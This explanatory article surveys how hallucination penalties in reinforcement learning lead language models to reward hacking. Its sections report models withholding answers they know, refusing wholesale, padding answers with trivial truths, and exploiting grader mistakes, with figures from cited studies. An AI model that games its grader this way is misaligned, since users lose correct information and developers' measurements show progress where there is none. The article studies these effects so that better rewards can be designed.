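# Reward hacking by hallucination penalties: how models learn to hedge, omit or game the grader

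## What is a hallucination penalty, and what counts as gaming it?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods as fact. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. The term also covers claims that the model's source does not support, such as a figure in a summary that is not in the original document. One way to reduce hallucinations is to add a hallucination penalty, a term in the training reward that lowers an answer's score for false or unsupported claims.

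A model can lower its measured hallucination rate by getting more facts right. It can also do so by saying less, refusing to answer, softening its wording until no claim is definite enough to be wrong, or producing text that the grading program wrongly marks as accurate. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that the reward's designers did not want. A falling hallucination rate alone does not show whether a model has improved or found a hack.

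### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picking one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. The same question can therefore get different answers. Pretraining sets the initial probabilities by fitting the model to a very large body of text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts them using scores. For each prompt, the training software samples several answers, and a grader gives each one a number called the reward. The grader may be a simple program that compares the answer with a reference, or a second language model that judges it. The software then updates the model's internal parameters to make higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable, and repeats the process with new prompts.

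Training reinforces an answer based only on its score, so an answer that scored well because the grader made a mistake is reinforced in the same way as one that scored well because it was right. Any length or tone that tends to accompany high scores also becomes more common, whether or not it is related to truth.

How strongly each answer counts depends on the algorithm. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each sampled answer with the other answers to the same prompt. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give the quantity at its centre, the advantage of an answer:

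advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes an answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" None got it right. Suppose a model in training answers this question eight times, giving the right title twice, a wrong title four times and "I don't know" twice. If the grader gives 1 for the right title and 0 for anything else, the right answers have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six have −0.58, so the update discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong title. If the grader also deducts a point for each wrong title, the right answers get +1.51, the wrong ones −0.90 and "I don't know" +0.30, so the update makes "I don't know" more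 probable.

The comparison covers only the sampled answers, so training cannot reinforce "I don't know" if no answer in the group contains it. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt does not change the model.

Many training runs also include a KL anchor, a term that penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, and Che and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.001 and 0.05. The anchor discourages the model from drifting out of ordinary language into odd text that the grader scores highly. However, it does not measure truth, so it preserves the model's old hallucinations as much as its good habits. It also does not reliably prevent abstention collapse, in which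 the model drifts towards refusing nearly everything, including questions it can answer.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Developers turn to penalties because the most common way of scoring answers encourages hallucination. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an exam in which a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or a blank earns 0. A guess with probability q of being right then earns q points on average, so guessing beats leaving a blank whenever q is above zero. They prove in Observation 1 that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. They also compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. Model A says so whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates, while Model B guesses when it is unsure and gets a higher score.

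Kalai and colleagues checked ten prominent benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but saying "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor to the preprint, adds an example from released models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes many fewer errors, yet its accuracy is slightly lower.

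This argument is about tests, and a test score is not a training reward, but tests influence training in two ways. Kalai and colleagues stress that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by their benchmark scores. More directly, reinforcement learning on mathematics often uses the test's scoring rule as its reward. Ravikumar (2026), in the position paper *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, describes the case of GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems: any response without the matching number earns zero, so declining to answer never earns more than a wrong answer.

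Experiments fit this account. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports that all four open models it studied refused unanswerable questions less often after training on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of word problems fell from 30% to 8%. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets. Where abstaining was the right response, models with extra training for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts, although that average comes from only two pairs of models.

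The comparison by Shi and colleagues is the cleaner evidence, since it sets each model against itself before and after training. They also changed the reward. When they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave 1 point for refusing those, the same Qwen model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 85%, against 90% after the standard training. Changing what earned a point was enough to bring the refusals back, at some cost in right answers. (Their algorithm was PPO, an older relative of GRPO.)

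### The two main forms of penalty

For questions with a short answer, the usual rule gives +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where λ is the size of the penalty. Let q again be the probability that the model's answer is right. The expected score of answering is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better when (1 + λ)q is larger than λ, which means when

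q > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, a result that Che and colleagues credit to Chow in 1970. With λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With λ = 4 it rises to 0.8. A model with a 70% chance of being right should therefore answer when λ = 1, where answering gains 0.4 points on average, but abstain when λ = 4, where answering loses 0.5. Setting λ to 0 lowers the threshold to 0 and restores plain accuracy scoring.

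The right value of λ can't be calculated, because it depends on how much harm an error does in a given use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They propose printing the scoring rule next to the question, as some examiners do. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its confidence is above t, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. A threshold of 0.9 therefore means a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75; the formula gives 3.) A model that sees the rule can adjust to it, whereas a model trained under a hidden penalty has to learn one fixed degree of caution.

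Giving credit for abstaining, which some designers prefer to deducting points for errors, creates the same incentives, including the bad ones. The two schemes' scores differ only by a shift and a rescaling. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and an error earns 0, then subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is the penalty rule. GRPO removes even this difference, because its advantage formula subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation.

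Long answers, such as biographies and summaries, can be partly right, so they need a different form of scoring. In their theory, Kalai and colleagues count any response with at least one falsehood as an error, though they note that degrees of error would be more natural. Claim-level rewards measure those degrees. A program splits the answer into claims, which are single checkable statements, and compares each with a reference text or search results. The simplest score is factual precision, the share of claims that are supported. A biography with ten claims, eight of them supported, scores 0.8. Another formula adds 1 for each supported claim and subtracts λ for each unsupported one, which gives the same biography 8 − 2λ points. Under this formula, including a claim raises the expected score only if that claim's probability of being supported is above λ/(1 + λ).

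Precision does not measure the detail level, the number of supported claims. A biography with one safe sentence gets a perfect 1.0 and beats the one with eight true claims and two false ones. At λ = 1, the counting formula gives the fuller biography 6 points and the single sentence 1, but at λ = 4 the fuller biography gets 0 and the single sentence scores higher again.

### Four responses to a penalty

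The guessing that accuracy scoring encourages is itself a form of reward hacking. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the term in this sense, describing models that learn to sound confident because human raters, and the reward models that learn from those raters, prefer confident answers. A penalty removes much of the incentive to guess. The dissertation question illustrates what a model may do next. The true title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, but GPT-4o, one of the chatbots in the 2025 test, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". If developers use λ = 1 to train a model that gives such answers, and it stops giving the false title, any of four quite different things may have happened.

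The model may know more, where "knowing" an answer means only giving the right one on most tries. It now gives the true title, perhaps because training taught it to search before answering, and it earns the full point.

The model may abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose its guesses would name a different title each time and be right one time in ten. Answering would then lose 0.8 points on average, so the model writes "I don't know" and scores 0.

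A model may withhold information it could give correctly. For example, it might write "I don't know" even though, without the penalty, it would produce the correct title nine times in ten, and answering would score 0.8 points on average. In a longer reply, it might mention that Kalai worked on machine learning but leave out the title, the university and the year, even though it could have supplied all three.

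The model may instead exploit the grader. If the grader is a program that searches the reply for the reference title, the model can pass by listing many candidate titles. If the grader checks whether each claim is true, the model can write that the dissertation has a title, that it concerns machine learning and that a university accepted it, all of which is true but useless to the person asking. A language model acting as judge may accept a false title if the reply sounds confident enough. Such judges make mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues used one to recognise abstentions, in a test and not in training, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. In training, any bad reply that the grader accepts earns reward every time it appears.

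The intended outcome is a model that knows more. When a model abstains because it doesn't know the answer, it spares the user a guess that was probably false and lets them look elsewhere. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* sets two aims, to get as many correct answers as possible and as few incorrect ones. Withholding a known answer serves the second aim but hurts the first, because the user loses a correct answer the model could have given. Exploiting the grader leaves the user with a false or empty reply and makes the developers' measurements show progress where there is none.

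Whether an abstention counts as withholding depends on the answering threshold. A model that abstains at 70% confidence under λ = 4 is following the scoring rule, and if that is too cautious, the remedy is to lower λ. Ravikumar rightly distinguishes abstentions due to uncertainty from refusals based on safety policy.

Whether withholding counts as reward hacking depends on the form of the penalty. Under factual precision it does, because dropping a true but doubtful claim can raise the score. Under the short-answer rule, declining a question with a 90% chance of success lowers the expected score. Refusing every question, however, scores exactly 0, which beats answering every question whenever the model's average chance of being right is below the threshold. That condition is easy to meet. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested scored below zero.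 A model can therefore raise its score by refusing everything, although it would score higher still by choosing its questions well.

The wording of an answer also doesn't reveal which case it belongs to. Models can fail to express doubts that they register internally. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models can tell internally whether a problem is solvable, but still don't abstain when it isn't. In withholding, the mismatch is reversed, because the model knows the answer but doesn't give it. The ignorant model and the withholding model in the dissertation example wrote the same three words, so a grader that reads only the answer gives both of them 0.

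## Why do long answers lose detail when false claims are penalised?

A model can answer a short question or abstain, and if it says "I don't know", the reader knows that something is missing. In a long answer, it makes a similar choice for every fact it might include, but the reader can't see what it leaves out. A biography missing half its facts can read like a complete one. Hallucination penalties push models towards such answers because of how graders score long text.

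### How claim-based grading works

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set out the method that most later graders follow. A language model splits the answer into claims, called atomic facts, because whole sentences are too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported information. For each fact, a program retrieves passages from a trusted source (Wikipedia), and a second language model uses them to judge whether the fact is true. The score is factual precision, the share of facts judged true, averaged over all answers except refusals.

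*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted the method to answers that mix facts with advice, opinion or fiction. Its program extracts only verifiable claims, which are statements about a single event or state in the world, and reads the neighbouring sentences to replace "he" with a name. It searches Google for each claim, and a model compares the claim with up to ten results. *VeriFastScore* (2025) counts 23 claims in an average answer of 14 sentences. Grading that answer takes about 60 calls to models and search engines and 100 seconds. At that rate, grading the eight sampled answers of one GRPO group takes about 480 calls.

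A grader can mark a claim "unsupported" even if it is true. Annotators for Song and colleagues checked 320 claims against search results and found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted and the rest undecided. The grader labels both contradicted and undecided claims "unsupported". Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) later audited its verdicts on 300 claims in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Where their two annotators agreed, the grader was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A penalty based on such verdicts also falls on true facts that are hard to confirm, so a model can raise its score by leaving them out.

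### Why recall is hard to measure

Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that scores high on precision. It explains how her father's annulment removed her from the line of succession, but not how she returned to it and became queen. Detecting this omission requires measuring recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes.

The difficulty is deciding which facts are relevant. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) studies an easy case, in which the user supplies a list of claims and the answer should contain all of them. The paper notes that it is usually impossible to list everything an ideal answer to an open question would contain.

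The common substitute is a target number of claims, K. Recall is then the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, and the harmonic mean of precision and recall is called F1@K. The choice of K can change which answer scores higher. Suppose one answer has 20 claims, 17 of them supported, and another has five claims, all supported. With K at 20, the long answer scores 0.85 and the short one 0.40. With K at 5, the long answer scores 0.92 and the short one 1.

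There is no agreed way to choose K, the preset claim count. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. These can differ widely. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, the untrained model's biographies averaged 27.6 claims, of which 12.0 were supported. Even with one definition, changing which models were compared altered K enough to move the score of identical answers by more than 0.1. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) calls such preset counts coarse and potentially unreliable.

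A more direct approach is to check answers against a list of reference facts. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) compile facts from external sources, weight them by relevance and importance, and check which ones an answer contains. They find that current models do much better on precision than on recall, and cover the most important facts better than the full set. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to detecting withholding, because it checks the trained model's answers against correct facts that the model could already express before this training.

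A checklist still has limits. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the example of explaining how an everyday object reached its modern form, where an answer can get each milestone right but put them in the wrong order. *LongRecall* (2025), a method for measuring recall, leaves completeness in fully open-ended answers to future work.

### The arithmetic of omission

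Suppose a model could include 20 claims in a biography, with an average chance of 85% that each is supported. The five most likely to be supported have a 98% chance each, so the other 15 average about 81%. We assume the claims are independent. The table compares a biography with all 20 claims to one with only those five, using the rules from the previous section, where λ is the penalty for an unsupported claim.

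| Expected result | All 20 claims | 5 surest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 17 | 4.9 |
| Factual precision | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Chance that every claim is supported | 4% | 90% |
| Supported minus unsupported (λ = 1) | 14 | 4.8 |
| Supported minus 4 × unsupported (λ = 4) | 5 | 4.5 |
| Supported minus 9 × unsupported (λ = 9) | −10 | 4.0 |

The short biography omits about twelve true claims and three false ones. It scores higher on precision because adding a claim raises the expected share of supported claims only if the new claim is more reliable than the average of the existing ones. An all-or-nothing reward, given only when every claim is supported, discourages added detail even more. Each new claim multiplies the chance of earning the reward by its own probability of being right, so even a claim with a 99% chance of being right lowers the expected reward.

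GRPO quickly turns this difference into training pressure. In a group of eight answers to one prompt, seven might include all twenty claims and one only the five surest. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the short answer is the only one rewarded in about seven out of ten such groups. When that happens, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each long answer gets −0.38. The update makes short answers more probable without teaching the model anything about the subject.

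The example assumes that a model's extra claims are less reliable than its first ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at different lengths. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. It fell when the model had to write more on one topic. Two 200-word passages on early life and career reached 88.3%, while 400-word passages on each reached 86.0%. Early mistakes did not cause the decline, since adding a false detail to the first sentence, such as a wrong birth date, left the rest of the biography as accurate as before. The amount of preceding text made no difference either. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its more reliable facts first and then turns to less certain ones.

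Claims that a model is less certain about can still be mostly true. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the figures imply that about 89% of the claims in the additional 400 words of a 500-word biography were accurate. A model that cuts those words raises its precision by four percentage points, but most of the claims it discards are true.

The assumption that claims fail independently holds within an answer but not across subjects. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims and almost none between claims further apart. But their measure removes each answer's overall error rate, which varies widely. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. If precision were 99% for half the subjects and 71% for the rest, the average would still be 85%, but a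 twenty-claim biography would be fully supported 82% of the time for the first half and 0.1% for the second. The pressure to shorten is therefore strongest on obscure subjects, where leaving claims out removes the most false ones for each true one lost.

### Copying and shortening in earlier work

Summarisation researchers met a version of this problem before chatbots were common. A summariser can avoid unsupported statements by copying sentences from its source. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how faithful summaries are at each degree of copying and used the results as a baseline. The methods they examined for improving faithfulness did not consistently beat this baseline at the same degree of copying, so more copying could explain much of their apparent gain. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment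 Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded a summariser when a second model classified its summary as implied by the source. They warn that as consistency improves, summaries may become less informative or copy more from the source.

Later work on open-ended answers often used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) sampled several answers to each prompt and, in every pair, preferred the one with the higher truthfulness score. An answer could score higher because its facts were better or because it included fewer doubtful ones, and this rule treated both cases the same.

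Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured the side effects of this kind of training in *FLAME*. Their starting model, a version of Llama-2 70B, wrote biographies with an average of 21.1 correct and 26.8 false facts. Training on factuality pairs alone reduced these to 19.8 and 23.9 and made the biographies about 5% shorter. On a broader set of factual requests, correct facts rose from 16.7 to 17.5 and false ones fell from 29.0 to 19.0. But a judge comparing general answers preferred this model to one trained for helpfulness in only 41% of cases.

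Lin and colleagues therefore trained on both kinds of pairs and discarded factuality pairs whose answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction. Their complete method also changed the earlier fine-tuning, and it produced biographies with 25.9 correct facts and 28.5 false ones. The resulting model wrote a short biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, and a detailed one of the better-known Ji Sung. Omission is useful when, as here, the amount of detail depends on how much information the model has about the person.

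The gains did not carry over when Amatya and colleagues retrained this method and four others on one smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with smaller training budgets than the originals. All five methods reduced the number of supported claims per biography, four of them from 12.0 to between 10.1 and 11.7, and the fifth, FAITH, to 0.4. FAITH's one-sentence biographies nevertheless had the highest precision, 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model. Its very short training answers probably explain the brevity better than any penalty does, but a ranking by precision would still put FAITH first.

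On the broader set of factual requests, most of FAITH's answers contained no extractable claim, so its precision depended heavily on how those answers were scored. It was 0.101 when they counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out.

### What an all-or-nothing reward did to two models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures on this effect in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two small open models, MiMo-7B-RL-0530 and Qwen3-4B, for 140 steps with a variant of GRPO without a KL anchor. The training data combined short questions with two kinds that called for long answers. Some were about a document given to the model, typically 8,000 to 20,000 tokens long. Others were open questions on topics where MiMo had partial knowledge, and only the grader saw the reference documents.

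The grader was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It gave a long answer 1 point if the references supported every claim and 0 otherwise. It then deducted up to 0.2 for faulty formatting and up to 0.2 for thin content.

Wang and colleagues then tested the models on questions about documents, 100 biography prompts and 100 prompts from LongFact, a set of requests for factual descriptions. In one version of the training, the grader checked only the final answer, and in the other it checked a summary of the model's reasoning. The table gives the average number of claims per answer and the share that were correct. The number of supported claims is calculated by multiplying these two figures.

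| Model and test | Before training | After, final answer graded | After, reasoning summary graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, documents | 14.2 × 85.2% = 12.1 | 6.2 × 95.4% = 5.9 | 5.4 × 94.0% = 5.1 |
| MiMo, biographies | 19.7 × 19.1% = 3.8 | 9.6 × 32.7% = 3.1 | 11.3 × 27.2% = 3.1 |
| MiMo, LongFact | 23.3 × 84.7% = 19.7 | 15.9 × 90.5% = 14.4 | 15.9 × 91.2% = 14.5 |
| Qwen, documents | 8.5 × 83.6% = 7.1 | 4.5 × 92.6% = 4.2 | 4.2 × 93.1% = 3.9 |
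| Qwen, biographies | 16.6 × 28.7% = 4.8 | 5.2 × 52.2% = 2.7 | 8.0 × 75.7% = 6.1 |
| Qwen, LongFact | 22.6 × 89.9% = 20.3 | 11.2 × 96.2% = 10.8 | 14.7 × 97.3% = 14.3 |

Claim accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons, but the number of supported claims fell in eleven. In six, it fell by 41% to 58%. The exception is Qwen's biographies in the version with reasoning summaries, where supported claims rose from 4.8 to 6.1 while unsupported ones fell from 11.8 to 1.9. So this kind of training can add correct detail.

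Whether the lost detail was a fair price depends on the test. In the version that graded final answers, Qwen's biographies lost about two supported claims each and more than nine unsupported ones, a trade that most readers would accept. On LongFact, Qwen gave up about five supported claims for every unsupported one it removed. By the counting rule, that pays only if a false claim does more than five times as much harm as a true one does good. The document questions are the plainest case of withholding. MiMo had the source text in front of it and still stated half as many supported claims. (Some of those claims may have been superfluous, since a claim count doesn't measure how well an answer serves the question.)

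Refusals could explain much of the rise in fully correct answers, because the evaluation counted a refusal with no claims as correct. Qwen's share of fully correct biographies rose from 5% to 44%, but the researchers found by hand that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography prompts. Refusals could make up about 30 of those 44 points. MiMo refused about 20% of the prompts, which could account for almost all of the 21% it reached when the grader checked final answers. But refusals don't explain all the loss of detail. Even if 30% of Qwen's biographies contained no claims, the others would have averaged about 7 or 11 claims each, depending on the version, compared with 16.6 before training.

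The reward favoured refusal. Under the grading instructions that Wang and colleagues print, sentences that need no factual support, such as disclaimers, do not count against an answer. A refusal would therefore score at least 0.8, which is 1 point minus a penalty of at most 0.2 for thin content. The twenty-claim biography from the earlier example would score 0.04 on average.

Wang and colleagues also tried precision as the reward instead of the all-or-nothing score, but it brought only a marginal advantage in claim accuracy. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a similar all-or-nothing reward but keeps the KL anchor to preserve the correct answers the starting model already gives. The anchor discourages large changes in length, but a shorter answer is still more likely to earn the reward.

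### Three attempts to restore the detail

Wang and colleagues recognised the shortening as reward hacking and compared three ways to counter it. The deduction for thin content, which they call an information-density penalty, was already part of the reward that produced the results above. The grader deducted 0.2 for an answer with no extra details, 0.1 for one with some and nothing for a rich one. These amounts are too small to change the incentive. In the earlier example, going from five claims to twenty avoids at most 0.2 in deductions but loses 0.86 in expected reward. The printed instructions also give the top mark for completeness to a "complete, clear, and concise explanation" and a lower one to an overly verbose answer, so the grader could reward brevity even when scoring completeness.

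Another option was a win rate against the model before training. A judge compared each new answer with one from that model and gave a bonus of 1 if the new answer was more informative, regardless of accuracy. The number of claims barely rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that the old answers contained so many hallucinations that the judge kept preferring the new, shorter ones. If so, GRPO would have cancelled most of the bonus, because nearly every answer in a group would have received it.

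The claim-count ratio divided the number of claims in the new answer by the number in the starting model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. It made answers longer late in training but produced the lowest accuracy of the three on all three tests. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the ratio counts every claim, supported or not, so a model that has run out of reliable facts can bring the count back up by adding unreliable ones.

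They conclude that the choice depends on whether an application needs maximal accuracy or can accept more hallucinations to get more detail. Accuracy and detail conflict partly because the claims that a longer answer adds are the ones the model is less sure of, and partly because some rewards measure length without checking whether the added claims are true. Counting only supported claims would stop rewarding false ones, although a model could still reach the target with true facts that are barely relevant to the question.

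## Does rewarding detail as well solve the problem?

Rewarding a model for supported claims removes much of the incentive to leave things out. But it also creates an incentive to add things nobody asked for, because most graders check whether a claim is true, not whether it helps answer the question.

### How padding lowers an error rate

Suppose a model writes a composer's biography containing 20 claims, four of them false. It then adds 20 trivial truths, such as that composers write music and that orchestras perform it. The error rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the reader still gets the same four false claims. Researchers call this dilution. Correcting two of the errors would also have brought the rate down to 10%, but that requires knowing about the composer, whereas the model can add trivial truths on any subject.

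The table scores these answers, and a shortened one, under three of the rewards from the previous sections.

| Answer | Factual precision | True minus false claims | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 16 true, 4 false | 0.80 | 12 | 0 |
| Padded: 36 true, 4 false | 0.90 | 32 | 0 |
| Two errors corrected: 18 true, 2 false | 0.90 | 16 | 0 |
| Shortened: 5 true, 0 false | 1.00 | 5 | 1 |

In every column, either padding or shortening the answer scores higher than correcting two of its errors. Padding receives no credit under the all-or-nothing reward because the four false claims remain.

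### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from early experiments at Meta. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered many correct facts about immigration law instead. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but only one of its facts was about Wildes.

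Their reward has three terms, with a flat score of −1 for answers in the wrong format:

reward = F / (T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to an answer from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b set how much detail and relevance count.

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The added 1 also rewards length. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.50, one with five scores 0.83 and one with fifty scores 0.98. In the previous section's example, the five-claim biography beat the twenty-claim one by 0.98 to 0.85 on plain precision. With the added 1, the gap almost disappears (0.82 to 0.81). But the added 1 also rewards padding, so the padded answer in the table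 above would score 0.88 and the shortened one 0.83.

The second term grows with every supported claim, but by less each time. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 supported claims to 20 adds about as much as going from 20 to 40.

The third term is meant to catch answers like the one about Wildes. The judge during training is the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It writes its own answer to the question and then decides whether that answer or the trained model's is better.

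Chen and colleagues fine-tuned this model on about 3,000 prompts, using the most precise of ten sampled answers to each, and then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more. They ran the VERISCORE grader's steps in parallel, which cut the time for checking an answer from two minutes to under five seconds. They tested on six sets of prompts. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

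| Terms in the reward | a | b | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
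| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When rewarded for precision alone, the model halved its unsupported claims and made more supported ones, but GPT-4o preferred its old answers more often than not. Chen and colleagues attribute this to less relevant facts in the new answers. The rise in supported claims is surprising, since they also warn that precision rewards shorten answers. The initial fine-tuning cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5, but reinforcement learning then raised them above their original level. The 1 added to the denominator of the precision reward may have helped.

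Adding the detail term produced the best precision, the most supported claims of any reward without a heavy weight on detail, and the worst win rate. The researchers found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but less pertinent. Judged by claim counts alone, this model would have looked better than the one trained on precision. However, the detail term added little to the reward. Going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds about 0.002, while the accompanying rise in precision adds about 0.05. Most of the incentive to pad therefore came from the precision term. Some of the difference between the two runs may also be chance, because the comparison gives only one figure for each setting.

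Adding relevance to the reward instead of detail raised the win rate to 54.4%, but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model. Its answers contain 23% more supported claims than the starting model's, although it was not directly rewarded for detail.

With all three terms in the reward, a small weight on detail produced about four more supported claims and two more unsupported ones. The larger weight raised the number of supported claims to 88% above the starting level, but the win rate fell below 50% again. At that weight, doubling the number of supported claims adds 0.07 to the reward, not much less than the 0.1 for winning the judge's comparison.

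A second method in the same study shows that controlling length does not remove the need to check relevance. The researchers trained a model with DPO on pairs of answers that differed in precision but had similar lengths. Its precision was 67.8%, practically the same as the main model's, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

With the relevance term, the gain in helpfulness was uneven. The main model's win rate was 65.2% on LongFact but 50.4% on a set of real user instructions and 47.1% on the hardest prompts. No human raters checked the answers. In a sample answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the trained model leaves out several of the starting model's invented details and adds the hospital's address. It then repeats the address and remarks that the location is "easily accessible to a large population". A judge that compares whole answers can fail to penalize such padding, and judges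 have other weaknesses that a model can exploit.

### Rewarding expected facts

Another way to keep padding from earning reward is to decide in advance which facts count. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Baidu, does this with a method called Dual-Fact Alignment. Before training, the researchers sample eight answers to each question from the starting model, split them into claims and check the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, form a checklist.

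During training, the recall reward is the share of checklist items that the new answer states correctly. Omitting or contradicting an item lowers this share, and a separate precision reward penalises contradictions again. Facts about immigration law would earn no recall reward on the question about Wildes unless they were on the checklist. They could be on it if the starting model had padded its own answers, so removing unimportant items matters.

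A checklist covers only the claims on it, so a model could fill the rest of its answer with invented claims. To discourage this, a second, smaller model estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and the average of these estimates becomes a truthfulness reward. A model could still raise the average by adding easy true claims to offset false ones, so a length penalty and a small bonus for general answer quality discourage such padding.

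The researchers varied the weights on Qwen2.5-14B and tested the results on LongWiki, a set of questions built from Wikipedia. The table gives recall against a preset count of 32 claims.

| Reward | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 |
| Both | 0.681 | 0.552 |

The checklist alone kept the detail but did not improve precision. The truthfulness reward alone raised precision by cutting recall almost in half, and on LongFact a judge preferred its answers to the starting model's only 37% of the time. Combining the two raised precision by 12 points without any loss of recall, and the model won 95% of the LongFact comparisons.

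However, a simple bonus for the number of claims did nearly as well as the checklist. On a related model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reward based on FActScore precision lowered LongWiki recall from 0.503 to 0.472. The claim bonus raised it to 0.616, and the complete checklist method to 0.663. The checklist method also had a somewhat higher win rate on LongFact (79% against 70%), which may reflect more relevant facts. On Factory, a set of especially hard prompts, the combined score for precision and recall was 0.247 with the claim bonus and 0.242 with the checklist.

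The checklist discourages the model from withholding facts, but it gives no recall credit for a true and relevant fact that the starting model left out of all eight answers. The Baidu researchers accept this because they want the model to express what it has learned rather than acquire new facts.

### Weighting claims and delaying the penalty

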